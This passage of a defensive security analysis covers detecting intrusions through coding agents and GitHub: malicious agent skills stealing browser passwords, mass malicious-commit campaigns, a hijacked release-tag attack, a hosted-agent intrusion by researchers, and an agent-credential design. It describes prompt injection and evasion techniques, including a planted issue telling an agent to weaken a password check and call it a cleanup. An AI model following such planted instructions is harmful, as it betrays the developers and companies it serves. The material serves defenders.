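The three-outcome rule would miss an intruder who needs only one of those outcomes. In Mitiga's interview case, the hijacked agent stole a cloud key and sent it away, but it opened no tunnel and installed nothing on the laptop, so even the two-outcome rule would have missed it. Both rules would also miss the blocked Keychain dump in Elastic's Cursor case. An intruder who stole a password in one session and installed a launch agent in the next would also evade both rules, unless the company also combined alerts by machine over several days.

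Elastic has moved its own rule in this direction. In February, Elastic (2026) released a critical-severity rule that fired on almost any single endpoint alert from an agent's descendant processes. By November 25, Elastic (2026) had changed it to require at least two different detections under the same agent process. The rule runs every five minutes and looks back nine minutes, so two detections half an hour apart would not trigger it.

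The new version of the rule might not have fired on the July Mac either. It leaves out the "Persistence via GenAI Tool" alert, perhaps because that alert already identifies an agent. It also counts only alerts from Elastic's endpoint product, which excludes the two network rules. The malicious-file alert for ngrok would count if Claude Code was among its ancestor processes, but the rule would also need a different type of detection within the same few minutes. Two malicious files would not be enough, because the rule counts them as one type.

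A company can cover part of this gap by keeping separate alarms for outcomes that are rare and serious. If startup items cause five of the 100 daily false alarms in the example, checking all five takes 100 minutes a day. Such an alarm is practical only when it covers a narrow group of programs. Elastic's *Launch Service Creation and Immediate Loading*, a rule for launch agents on any Mac, has low severity and lists trusted applications as a source of false alarms. Limiting the alarm to processes descended from coding agents removes most of those applications. Elastic advises against closing such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor is the parent.

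### A plugin that stole browser passwords

The security company CyberProof reached a firm conclusion in a case that also involved a signed coding agent and a chain of ordinary programs. *How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats* (Chandran and Kavitha) describes an agent that a company had approved and installed on hundreds of machines. On one machine, the agent was set to run shell commands without asking for permission. Its folder of skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts) contained one whose name suggested a routine approval process.

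The package's scripts listed the running browsers, used the operating system's decryption function on their saved passwords and read the password database directly. Within the same 15 minutes, a second session did the same to another browser and also opened it with remote debugging on, which lets another program control it. The user saw no request for permission. Every program in the chain was legitimate, so signature checks found nothing. The endpoint software raised an alert because of the combination of decryption calls, reads of the password files and changes to the Python process's memory.

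That alert would not have been conclusive by itself. In its week of data, Sophos saw Claude Code close browser processes and run a Python script that read the browsers' stored credentials, but it did not conclude that an attacker was responsible. The CyberProof investigators also had the package, which was named after an approval process but contained hidden scripts that collected passwords. An honest developer has little reason to disguise password collection that way. The package also showed where the commands came from, which process ancestry could not.

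In the Elastic investigation, the launch agents called "tunnel" and "watchdog" appeared to run a tunnel and check on it, as their names suggest. This doesn't clear the activity, because an intruder can choose sensible names, but Elastic found no similar contradiction between names and behavior. To be as certain of an intrusion, Elastic would have needed to find a skill, a hook or a planted instruction that the developer had not knowingly accepted.

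CyberProof's published account also has gaps. It doesn't specify which agent was involved, how the package reached the machine or whether the passwords left it. The scripts' purpose is strong evidence of an attempted theft, but a company deciding which passwords to replace would also need the network records. Chandran and Kavitha recommend collecting the full prompt history and session logs in such cases, to distinguish a user's request from a malicious skill or a prompt injection.

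Elastic published a detection rule that links a change in an agent's skills folder to access to saved browser passwords within the next seven days. The rule is more useful than process ancestry alone because it connects the theft to its likely source. But it doesn't check which program touched the password file, so a browser saving a new password could set it off. Another Elastic rule is meant to find processes descended from an agent that read password files, but its query matches only files that a program renamed or modified, so it would miss a plain read. Companies should test both rules before relying on them, and Elastic advises starting in report-only mode.

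A domain's reputation can also settle a case. Field Effect, another security company, found a Cursor agent on a Mac downloading and running a file from an untrusted domain. The commands resembled normal agent work, but researchers had already linked the domain to a campaign that used fake Claude Code troubleshooting guides, and the file was AMOS, a macOS credential stealer. Domain reputation could not settle Elastic's case, because both developers and criminals use tunnel addresses from localhost.run, Cloudflare and ngrok.

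## Commits that nobody authorized (mass GitHub campaigns, 2025 and 2026)

On the Mac that Elastic investigated, the process records showed which program ran each command but not who had asked for it. A commit doesn't reliably show who made it either, because Git takes the author's name and email address from settings that anyone using the machine can change. In 2025 and 2026, attackers with stolen GitHub credentials pushed malicious commits to tens of thousands of repositories, some under the names of invented bots and some under the victims' own names. Most of the commits added or altered a workflow to send the repository's secrets to the attacker.

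### Author, committer, pusher and signature

Every commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who created that particular commit, for example by applying somebody else's patch. GitHub also records the pusher, the account whose credential uploaded the commit, which Git itself doesn't store. A person can add a cryptographic signature to a commit with a private key, and GitHub labels the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key it has on file for that person.

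| Item | Who supplies it | What a mismatch can mean | When it is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The machine that makes the commit | Somebody forged the name | A maintainer pushes a contributor's work, or a developer has two email addresses |
| Committer | The machine that makes the commit | Somebody forged the name or rewrote the commit | A rebase or a merge on GitHub's website changes the committer |
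| Pusher | GitHub, from the credential | Somebody stole a token or key | A bot pushes on a developer's behalf |
| Signature | Whoever holds the private key | The commit did not come from the named person's usual setup | The developer never signs commits, or has a new laptop |

An attacker can easily forge a commit's author, but has to steal another account's credential to push as that account. The attackers in these campaigns had stolen credentials, so GitHub's record of the pusher often names a victim. An investigator can use that record to decide which account to lock, but not to identify the intruder.

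### Five commits in 49 seconds

*The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) describes, from the owner's side, how the Miasma worm changed five open-source repositories belonging to one developer on June 3, 2026. The first commit is timestamped 22:38:51 UTC and the fifth 22:39:40. Each commit had "github-actions", a name that automated jobs often use, as its author and "chore: update dependencies [skip ci]" as its message. The "[skip ci]" tag stops GitHub from starting the usual workflows, so no test job ran that might have drawn attention to the change.

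Each commit touched six files. One was a 4.3-megabyte program on a single line. Four were settings files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code that ran the program when somebody opened the project, much as in Mini Shai-Hulud. The sixth was a test script that also ran it.

GitHub's API listed the commits as unsigned, which was a reason to look further but not proof of forgery. Florescu considers it proof because GitHub signs what its own bots do. GitHub does sign commits that people or programs make through its website and some of its API functions, but a workflow that runs the ordinary `git commit` command normally produces an unsigned commit under nearly the same bot name. Florescu's own commits from a laptop are also unsigned.

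Other checks were more conclusive. The project's only workflow had read-only access to the code, so it could not have pushed anything. The token that GitHub gives a workflow also normally works only in that workflow's own repository, so commits to five repositories in 49 seconds are hard to explain as routine automation. The commit message described a dependency update, which changes version numbers, but these commits added startup settings for four tools and a huge unreadable file.

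GitHub's activity page is a quicker check because it shows which account authenticated each push. A real workflow's push appears under the bot's account, while a push made with a stolen personal token appears under the token owner's.

Florescu's first sign of the compromise was an email at 04:15 UTC, about five and a half hours after the commits, saying that the account's password had changed. Florescu found the commits later that morning. Florescu suspects that GitHub changed the password while locking the account, but only the account's security log could confirm this, and Florescu no longer had access to it. On June 6, anyone who cloned the repositories could still get the malicious files, and Florescu could not remove them. On June 5, GitHub had taken 105 seconds to disable 73 Microsoft repositories with the same infection.

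Florescu never found out which credential the worm had used. It could have been an old token that still worked after Florescu had wiped both laptops some weeks earlier. The worm published no packages because the project's npm tokens had expired.

These checks may miss some malicious commits from the wider campaign. The worm included code to create commits through a GitHub API function that signs them automatically, so other victims may have malicious commits labeled "Verified". Researchers cited by Florescu say the intruder in the Microsoft attack dated a commit to 2020 and put it on a dormant branch. A search for recent commits by commit date would miss it because the committer can set that date, but a search by push time would find it because GitHub supplies that time.

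### What the three large campaigns changed

| Campaign | Active | Scale | What the commits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | September 2025 | 327 users, 817 repositories | Added a workflow called "Github Actions Security" |
| GhostAction's return | From August 31, 2026 | Over 500 accounts, tens of thousands of repositories | Added a similar workflow, often called "Security Audit" |
| Megalodon | May 18, 2026 | 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories | Planted malicious workflows |
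| wfx-loot | From November 10, 2026 | 4,837 accounts; malicious commits in at least 8,093 repositories | Mostly altered existing workflows |

GitGuardian discovered GhostAction through one Python project, FastUUID. The attacker used the maintainer's account to push a malicious workflow to the project on September 2, 2025, and GitGuardian received an internal alert three days later. The attacker had copied the names of the project's secrets from its real workflow into the malicious one. GitGuardian then searched its archive of public commits and found the same pattern in hundreds of other repositories.

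The commit was in plain view, but only 100 of the 817 repositories (about one in eight) had reverted it by the time GitGuardian began warning the owners. GitGuardian found no malicious packages, and PyPI (2025) invalidated the affected projects' publishing tokens after confirming that nobody had compromised a PyPI account. But some developers told GitGuardian that attackers were already using their Amazon keys and database passwords.

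The campaign returned in 2026 and ran for about five weeks before GitGuardian reported it in early October. On October 8, the attacker used the accounts of two well-known maintainers. Through one of them, which belonged to the original author of a database driver owned by Uber, the attacker pushed the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The new version also searched each repository's whole history for keys, including ones that developers had deleted years before. A victim therefore has to rotate every key that was ever in the code, as well as the secrets stored on GitHub.

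The attacker targeted repositories regardless of their importance. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that even repositories inactive for a decade received the workflow. Nobody is likely to read new commits in such a repository, but its secrets may still work.

The Megalodon attacker pushed about 15 commits a minute for just over six hours, from 11:36 to 17:48 UTC. Kowatek's *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* quotes the security company SafeDep, which found that the attacker rotated through four invented author names, such as build-bot and auto-ci, and seven commit messages that resembled routine maintenance. The attacker pushed the commits with stolen personal tokens or deploy keys, which are SSH keys that belong to one repository instead of a person.

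SafeDep found Megalodon through npm rather than GitHub. Its scanner detected a hidden script in an npm package from the company Tiledesk, according to Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours*. Tiledesk had unknowingly included the malicious workflow file when it published the package.

In GhostAction and Megalodon, outsiders found the pattern by comparing many repositories. Most owners affected by Megalodon saw only one new commit, with a dull message and a believable name. Unlike the owner of a single small project, a company with hundreds of repositories can make the same comparison internally by alerting when one account adds identical files to several of them within minutes.

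### The stealer that removed itself

The wfx-loot attacker first used a stolen account to open a harmless pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" to test whether the account could write to the repository. If the permissions and settings looked suitable, they pushed a script of about 1,500 lines that collected secrets when a workflow ran. The attacker then reverted the commit and deleted the workflow run, usually within a minute, according to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*.

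After the revert, the workflow file is identical to the one the team last reviewed, so comparing the two versions would find nothing. That comparison works well for settings that malware leaves in place, but here the investigator has to read every commit in between. If the attacker used a temporary branch and deleted it, the main branch's history won't contain the commits, so the investigator needs GitHub's record of pushes.

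Workflow runs are numbered consecutively, so deleting one leaves a gap. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), a missing run number on the attacker's commit is a more reliable sign that the stealer ran than the names and labels it sometimes leaves behind. Developers occasionally delete runs too, so a gap is meaningful mainly when it comes right after a suspicious commit. An organization's audit log may also record the deletion, as in TeamPCP's attacks.

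The test pull requests were a warning, but about 90% were still open when StepSecurity checked on the morning of November 12. Any account that opened one is compromised, even if the stealer never reached that repository. GitHub may never have notified some owners, because it does not normally notify people about their own activity and most of the requests were in repositories that the stolen account owned. In 10,431 cases, however, the account was a collaborator or a member of somebody else's organization, so other people could have seen the strange proposed change.

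Published network addresses became less useful within two days. From about 05:30 UTC on November 12, new copies of the script sent their data only to a Telegram chat, so blocking the original collection servers would not have stopped them.

Rotating the secrets might not remove the attacker either. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the script uses the cloud credentials it finds to try to create long-lived Amazon keys, change an Amazon role so that any Amazon account can use it, and set up Azure applications to accept logins from workflows in the compromised repository. A victim has to find and undo each of these changes in the cloud account.

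### What the headline numbers count

News reports described wfx-loot as an attack on tens of thousands of repositories, which is true only of the test pull requests. These are the main counts:

| Count | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 61,764 repositories | Aikido | Repositories where stolen accounts opened test pull requests |
| Over 63,000 pull requests | StepSecurity | The same tests, up to 07:40 UTC on November 12 |
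| 8,093 repositories | SafeDep | Malicious commits on the main branches of public repositories, up to 04:36 UTC on November 12 |
| At least 1,806, later 1,835 repositories | Aikido | Repositories where the stealer ran |

The first and last of these come from Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. The Hacker News reported on November 12 that the stealer had run in 1,806 repositories. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported 1,835 a day later, probably because Aikido was still counting. Even the higher figure is only 3% of the repositories the attacker tested, but it is a minimum, since outsiders cannot see private repositories and the script had settings for those.

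The GhostAction figures from 2026 differ because they cover different things. GitGuardian's figure of 772 repositories is from September. StepSecurity counted the 345 repositories that the two maintainers' accounts changed on October 8. Socket's figure is the largest, at tens of thousands, and covers more than 500 accounts since October 7. The headline of Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) gives a much lower figure, probably because the count rose after Socket chose the headline.

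Megalodon's numbers are the easiest to check. They come from SafeDep, which published a list of all 5,718 commits, as StepSecurity notes.

The same victims appear in several campaigns. Aikido found that accounts hit by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot in November, though it thinks two different groups were responsible. In more than 100 repositories, the second attacker put the stealer into the workflow file that GhostAction had left there. The owners of those repositories had not removed the first malicious file and apparently had not revoked the credential used to add it.

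### Holding a suspicious workflow before it runs

An alert after a push comes too late to protect secrets if the workflow starts within seconds. GitHub (2026) announced on July 28 that it would hold workflow runs in public repositories that look malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them. The collaborator must be logged in to the website, so a stolen token is not enough to approve a held run.

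The hold worked well against a campaign that Wiz had been tracking since September 15. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) recovered more than 13,500 malicious branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The workflow on each branch printed the repository's secrets into its own log in a disguised form. The attacker then downloaded the log from GitHub and deleted the run. The data left through GitHub's own API, so defenders had no attacker's server to block. But every public run that Wiz checked had never started because it was still waiting for approval.

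GitHub does not apply the hold to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, and Gheist's workflows ran there. In some organizations, the attacker switched between tokens belonging to several users and bots within minutes and copied private repositories before adding the workflow. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from the same organizations to list secrets stored in Amazon's cloud.

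A company without useful GitHub logs could still find this activity in Amazon's CloudTrail log. It showed the company's own build jobs assuming cloud roles from branches whose names began with `ci-sync-`. If real deployments come only from the main branch, a role request from any other branch is a good reason to raise an alarm.

The hold did not stop every malicious run in public repositories. Socket confirmed successful runs of GhostAction's workflow in October, and wfx-loot ran in more than 1,800 repositories. GitHub can hold only the runs it recognizes as suspicious, which may be harder to do when the attacker edits an existing workflow, as in most of wfx-loot, than when the attacker adds the same new file to every repository.

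GhostAction's operators seem to have adapted as GitHub blocked more of their runs. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a fake GitHub security alert that led to a login page the attackers controlled. The page passed the victim's password and second-factor code to the real GitHub, then used the logged-in session to authorize an application that could change code and workflows. An attacker with that session might also be able to approve a held run. The group had also planted a credential stealer disguised as a font file in 94 repositories. VS Code could start it on a developer's own machine, where GitHub's hold has no effect.

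### Trivy's tags in March 2026

GhostAction's victims could find a new commit in their own repositories, but most of the companies affected by TeamPCP's compromise of Trivy had no change in theirs.

Many workflows use actions, which are ready-made steps that somebody else maintains. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, which is a name, such as a version number, that points to a particular commit. GitHub looks up the tag every time the workflow runs, so anyone who can move the tag can change what runs in every workflow that uses it.

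In late February, an automated attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow at Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy. The attacker stole a privileged access token and used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. Aqua Security disclosed the attack on March 1 and rotated its credentials, but missed some. On March 19, the attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious release of Trivy and redirect 75 or 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main action, according to GitGuardian. The attacker also moved all seven tags of a related action.

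Reviewing the main branch would not have revealed the attack, because a tag can point to any commit in the repository, even one that belongs to no branch, and moving the tag does not change the main branch. Companies that used the action would also have seen no change in their own workflow files, which still listed the same version number. The real scan still ran after the theft, so the output looked normal too.

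A maintainer can detect such a change by keeping a list of each tag and the commit it points to, and comparing it with GitHub's current list every few minutes. An investigator can also compare the tags on the server with those in a developer's clone from early March, because Git does not normally replace existing local tags when it downloads updates.

Publishers often move a tag such as v4 so that it always points to the newest release in that series, but a tag for one exact release should rarely move. At Trivy, nearly all the tags moved, including those for old versions, which no ordinary release process does.

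Users of an action can protect themselves by referring to a commit identifier, which nobody can redirect, instead of a tag. GitHub (2025) added a policy that lets administrators require this, along with a way to block a particular action or version. Using a commit identifier does not protect against a program that the action downloads when it runs. Companies also have to update the identifier from time to time, and an update made while the latest version is malicious would bring that version in. GitHub says that since July 2026 its update tool, Dependabot, has waited at least three days before proposing a new release, except for security updates.

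### Six alarms, in order of value

| Alarm | What it would have caught | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A change to a workflow file | GhostAction, Megalodon, Gheist and most of wfx-loot | A developer fixes a broken build |
| 2. A release tag that points to a different commit | Trivy | A publisher corrects a release minutes after making it |
| 3. A force-push to a shared branch | The vandalism at Trigger.dev | A team removes a password from its history |
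| 4. A push that bypasses review | Miasma and many of the workflow commits | An urgent repair |
| 5. A new deploy key or application | The application that GhostAction's phishing page authorized | A team connects a new service |
| 6. An edit to agent or editor settings | Miasma | A team changes its agent's instructions |

Workflow files are the first to monitor because there are few of them, they rarely change, and the workflows they define can access secrets. Florescu had last edited the affected project's workflow three weeks before the attack, so an alert on every edit would have created little work.

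SafeDep's wfx-loot data give a rough measure of how much this alarm would catch. The attacker altered an existing workflow in 7,309 of the 8,093 repositories, or 90%. In another 771, the attacker added a script that npm runs when somebody installs the project. An alarm that also covered new installation scripts would have caught about 99.8%. The true share is probably lower, because StepSecurity found that the attacker sometimes hid the stealer in ordinary shell scripts that a workflow already ran. These figures also don't measure how many false alarms the rule would cause in a busy company.

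GitHub's audit log doesn't list the files in a push, so the alarm needs another source. A GitHub webhook can notify a company's server of every push and list the files that each commit added, changed or removed. The alarm should cover every branch, since Gheist put its workflows on new ones. It should also cover the rest of the `.github` folder, because Miasma stored its program there without touching any workflow.

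These messages are less suitable for monitoring tags because GitHub doesn't send them for tags when more than three arrive in one push. An attacker who moved 75 tags at once would therefore go unreported. Regularly comparing the tags with a saved list would reveal the changes.

Force-pushes rank below moved tags because many teams use them every day on their own branches. Limiting the alert to the main and release branches prevents most false alarms. After GhostAction, PyPI observed that some maintainers had force-pushed to remove the malicious workflow from their project's history. This would set off the alert during the cleanup and makes the attack harder to investigate. Florescu recommends an ordinary revert instead, which leaves both the malicious commit and the revert visible.

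An alarm for commits that bypass review works only where a team requires reviews. In a small project whose owner pushes straight to the main branch, it would flag either every commit or none. Where reviews are normal, it can catch malicious changes in any kind of file, including shell scripts, which an alarm limited to workflow files would miss.

New keys and applications are worth checking because they can give an intruder access after the original token stops working. But an alert for new ones would have missed the deploy keys that Megalodon's attacker used, which apparently already existed, and some of the wfx-loot attacker's tokens, which belonged to an application that the victims had connected themselves.

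The alarm for edits to agent settings ranks last because only some attacks involve these edits and developers change the files often. It should rank higher for a public project that many people open in coding agents. It fits Miasma more directly than the other alarms do, and a narrow version that checks only for new commands that start automatically would produce few false alarms.

### What signatures and branch protection miss

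GitHub lets a repository's owner reject unsigned commits on a chosen branch. This rule would have blocked Miasma's five commits, because the worm didn't sign them. It also makes forged author names harder to use, because an attacker who invents an author called build-bot has no signing key that GitHub links to that name.

The worm's alternative method, creating the commit through GitHub's API, would have satisfied the rule because GitHub would have signed the commit itself after receiving a valid token. In that case, "Verified" means that GitHub created the commit for somebody with access, who could be a thief using a stolen token.

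A stolen signing key causes a similar problem, and an attacker on the developer's machine may not need to copy the key. If Git signs commits automatically, a hijacked coding agent that runs `git commit` on that machine may produce a commit with a valid signature. The author, committer, pusher and signature would then all match, so the identity checks in this section would find nothing wrong. Only the content of the change or the agent's session record could reveal the attack.

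An attacker can also act through an application that the account's owner has authorized. StepSecurity found that the wfx-loot attacker had opened 173 test pull requests from 19 accounts, using tokens issued to the GitHub application of Fly.io, a hosting company. Each pull request showed the account's owner as its author, but GitHub's API identified the application in the field `performed_via_github_app`, which most reviewers would never look at. StepSecurity found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io and does not know how the attacker obtained the tokens. An investigator can use the field to decide which application's access to revoke, since that access might still work after the owner's personal tokens are replaced.

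Branch protection, which stopped four of the force-pushes at Trigger.dev, can also require another person's approval before a change reaches the main branch. It does not cover tags, which need separate rules, so it would not by itself have prevented the Trivy attack.

It also does not necessarily protect secrets. GhostAction's workflow ran after a push to any branch, and Gheist always created a new branch. Unless the owner restricts a secret to certain branches, a workflow on an unreviewed branch can read it without changing the main branch. Owners can set this restriction with GitHub environments, which are groups of secrets with their own access rules. Gheist's tool requested environment secrets too, but an environment that accepts jobs only from the main branch should block those requests.

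Some protected branches accept a change once automated tests pass, without a reviewer's approval. The wfx-loot script could forge the test results, according to Zorz. A project can make this harder by accepting results only from the application that runs its tests.

A required review from a second person is stronger, as long as the attacker has only one account. In the organizations where Gheist's attacker held several users' tokens, one stolen account might have been able to approve another's change. Release bots are another weakness because teams often exempt them from review so they can publish without waiting. At Trivy, the attacker controlled such a service account.

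## Repository access through a hosted agent (OpenAI, September 2026)

On July 25, 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, reached OpenAI's internal code without stealing a GitHub credential, which attackers in the GitHub campaigns had needed before they could push a commit. The researchers took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and one of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub organization. Hacktron published its report on September 13.

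In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that a flaw in an image-processing library gave them control of the server behind OpenAI's community forum, and that a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on then let them into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Plumb (2026) adds in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the account owners did not have to do anything further.

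The researchers told the employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. The pull request proposed adding "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and the researchers' social media links to a documentation file, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of September 17. OpenAI did not accept the change.

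### A warning before the pull request

Hacktron gained control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC. Between 08:00 and 10:00 it sent a report to OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Between 13:30 and 15:30, at least three and a half hours after sending the report, it entered the employee's account and opened the pull request. The researchers then updated the report, contacted friends at OpenAI on X and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49, more than seven hours later, that it had fixed the problem.

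No published account mentions a security alarm at OpenAI. The intruders wanted OpenAI to know about the intrusion, and the company apparently learned of it from them.

OpenAI later reviewed its GitHub records and found only "limited reads" of private repository metadata and code changes, 张 reports. The accounts differ on what the researchers saw. 张 writes that they read files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realized they might reach sensitive data, while Plumb writes that they stopped before reading source code. Both could be true if the researchers read only documentation. The monorepo holds much of OpenAI's secret work on making its models faster and more efficient, but not the models' weights.

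On September 1, OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. The award covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side because, the company pointed out, its bounty program had excluded the forum. Two weeks before this intrusion, OpenAI's own agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. After the two incidents, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. In November, it announced that Hacktron would test OpenAI's connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

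The published reports leave out when the GitHub review began, how many employees' accounts were open to takeover, and whether anyone had used the same route earlier. The last omission matters most, because a thief would have had no reason to open a pull request announcing the break-in.

### No laptop to examine

Codex can run on a developer's machine or as a hosted agent. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes hosted tasks that run in the provider's containers, clone the repository and log in to GitHub with short-lived tokens. If an intruder starts such a task from their own browser, the employee's laptop may hold no trace of it. Investigators have no malware to find or process ancestry to follow, and the container may no longer exist when they start work.

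GitHub receives a valid request from an approved application acting for an approved employee. The request comes from the provider's servers whether the employee or an intruder started the task, so its location doesn't show which of them did. A clone-counting rule like the one in the Trigger.dev case would not fire either, because an intruder needs only one clone of a monorepo. As in the wfx-loot campaign, the account's owner might not have received a notification. The pull request was number 1186742, which suggests that one more would attract little attention.

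Short-lived tokens also give less protection here. A copied token stops working when it expires, but an intruder who controls the ChatGPT account can start another task, for which Codex gets a new token. Responders therefore have to end the account's ChatGPT sessions, disconnect GitHub from the account, and check every other service the employee had connected, which rootxharsh and colleagues say could include Slack and email.

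OpenAI was unusual in being both the victim and the agent's provider. Any other company would have to get part of the evidence from its provider.

### Connecting five records

To reconstruct such an intrusion, an investigator has to follow it from the login to the pull request:

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the AI service | The AI provider, and the company's login provider if it has one | A session from an unfamiliar network or device | A stolen session may involve no new login |
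| The agent's task | The AI provider | The prompt, the files the agent opened and its answer | Whether the employee typed the prompt |
| The token | The AI provider and GitHub | The application, the user and the time | Which task used it, if neither side recorded that |
| Repositories read | GitHub | Clones and some API requests | Which files a person saw |
| The pull request | GitHub | The account, the proposed change and often the application | Who asked for it |

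In the OpenAI case, the login record might have contained the clearest signal. 张 says the tokens that Hacktron took from the forum also worked on ChatGPT. If OpenAI's login service records which site it issued each token for, an alarm could flag any forum token used on ChatGPT, since there should be no innocent explanation for that use.

The evidence from GitHub is easier to get. A pull request stays visible, and GitHub's API can show which application opened it. But GitHub keeps clone entries for only a week, so those from July 25 would have been lost on August 1, six weeks before Hacktron's report, unless the company had its own copy.

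GitHub's audit log can mark a Copilot agent's session. For an outside agent such as Codex, GitHub can normally identify the application but not the prompt the agent was given.

OpenAI and Anthropic let enterprise customers export activity records, but the contents depend on the plan and the product. A customer that already collects Claude Code's event stream, as Elastic does, shouldn't assume the stream also covers sessions on Anthropic's servers. The safest way to find out is to run a drill in which one employee asks the hosted agent to read a file and open a harmless pull request. The next day, a colleague tries to find all five records. If the prompt or the token is missing, the company can ask the provider what it would release after a real intrusion, and how quickly.

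The drill should also test whether the records share an identifier. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 developers each start ten hosted tasks in an eight-hour day, all on the same monorepo. An investigator who knows only the minute of a suspicious clone would have about 21 candidate tasks. The account name usually narrows them to one. But if the employee and the intruder were using Codex at the same time, their tasks carry the same account name, and only a session identifier that links each task to a login can distinguish them.

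### Reading code and merging it

The fact that nobody merged Hacktron's pull request doesn't show whether the account could have merged it. An investigator has to establish separately what an identity was allowed to do and what it did:

| Power | Evidence that the identity had it | Evidence that somebody used it |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | The repository permissions of the user and the application | Clone and API entries, or code quoted in the agent's session |
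| Propose a change | Permission to push a branch and open pull requests | The new branch and the pull request |
| Merge a change | Write permission, plus the branch rules and the list of exempt accounts on that day | The merge, the account that made it and the approvals |

The settings may have changed since the intrusion, so the audit log's record of changes to permissions and branch rules is also evidence.

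Investigators can learn less from a clone entry when the repository was cloned to a hosted agent's container rather than a laptop. The container may have received the whole monorepo while the person using the agent saw only one file in the chat. The agent's session is the better record of what reached that person, provided that the container couldn't send data anywhere else. Without the session, a cautious company would have to treat the whole repository as exposed.

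Plumb explains that limiting what an agent can read is difficult in a monorepo because GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository. A company can restrict a GitHub application to chosen repositories and give it tokens that expire after an hour, but an agent that needs one folder can still read every folder in the repository. Required reviews can prevent a merge, but they don't limit what the agent can see. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, therefore suggests keeping code in separate repositories where the security boundaries really differ. He also advises starting an audit with the agent's credential, since it determines which repositories and other systems the agent can reach.

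Permission to open a pull request can be dangerous. At Nx, the attacker used a pull request to run a command in a badly written workflow, without anyone merging it. Hacktron changed only documentation, but an intruder with the same access might have tried to start a build job that holds secrets.

### Telling the agent from its user

If an employee's account opens a strange pull request, the employee may have asked for it, the agent may have misunderstood a request, or an intruder may have typed the prompt. Ganesan (2026) calls this problem missing attribution in *Agent Authenticator*, a design published in November. Ganesan writes that services can't tell an agent's actions from its user's, and that nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it. This is slightly too strong for GitHub, which can often name the application, but that name would have been the same for the employee and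 for Hacktron. Commit authors and signatures don't distinguish these cases either, because they identify an account or a key.

Ganesan proposes giving each agent a credential of its own, modeled on passkeys. A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key for one website, often kept in secure hardware, and the browser decides which site the key applies to. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because a person has to confirm each login. The proposed system would work like this:

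1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key for one agent and one service in secure hardware. The agent can't read the key, and nobody can copy it to another machine.
2. The employee uses their own passkey to sign a mandate. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a request naming the service and the action. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a hostile instruction can't make the agent log in to a fake site with a real site's key.
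4. For a risky action, the authenticator first sends a summary to the employee's phone or computer. The approval covers only that action.
5. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

GitHub could then see that an agent had acted, and under whose mandate. The authenticator would also keep a signed log of every request it approved or refused. Each entry would depend on the one before, and services would receive the latest link in the chain, so deletions would be detectable. Local actions that need no credential, such as file edits, wouldn't get the same protection, because the agent's own software would report them.

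Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of speed, security or ease of use. He compares the design with five past incidents and judges that it would have blocked three, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. The judgment on Nx looks optimistic because that malware took the developer's own GitHub token, which a hardware key for the agent protects only if the developer's other tools also stop leaving secrets on the disk.

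Hacktron's intrusion is not among the five. Hosted agents would get a new credential for each task. So if the employee had to sign every new mandate with a passkey, controlling the ChatGPT account would not have been enough. If one long-lasting mandate covered later tasks, the researchers might still have been able to start a task. Ganesan also excludes attacks that compromise a company's login provider, and Hacktron got in through a fault in OpenAI's login system.

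The design would not stop an authorized agent from following hostile instructions. For example, if a mandate allows an agent to read a monorepo and open pull requests in it, an attacker could plant text in an issue telling the agent to weaken a password check and describe the change as a cleanup. The authenticator would sign the request because the service, the action and the key are all permitted. Its log would correctly name the agent and the employee, but an investigator would need the session transcript to find the planted text. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker could misuse any service the mandate permits, and that employees may approve requests without reading them.

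A further weakness on laptops is that most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat.

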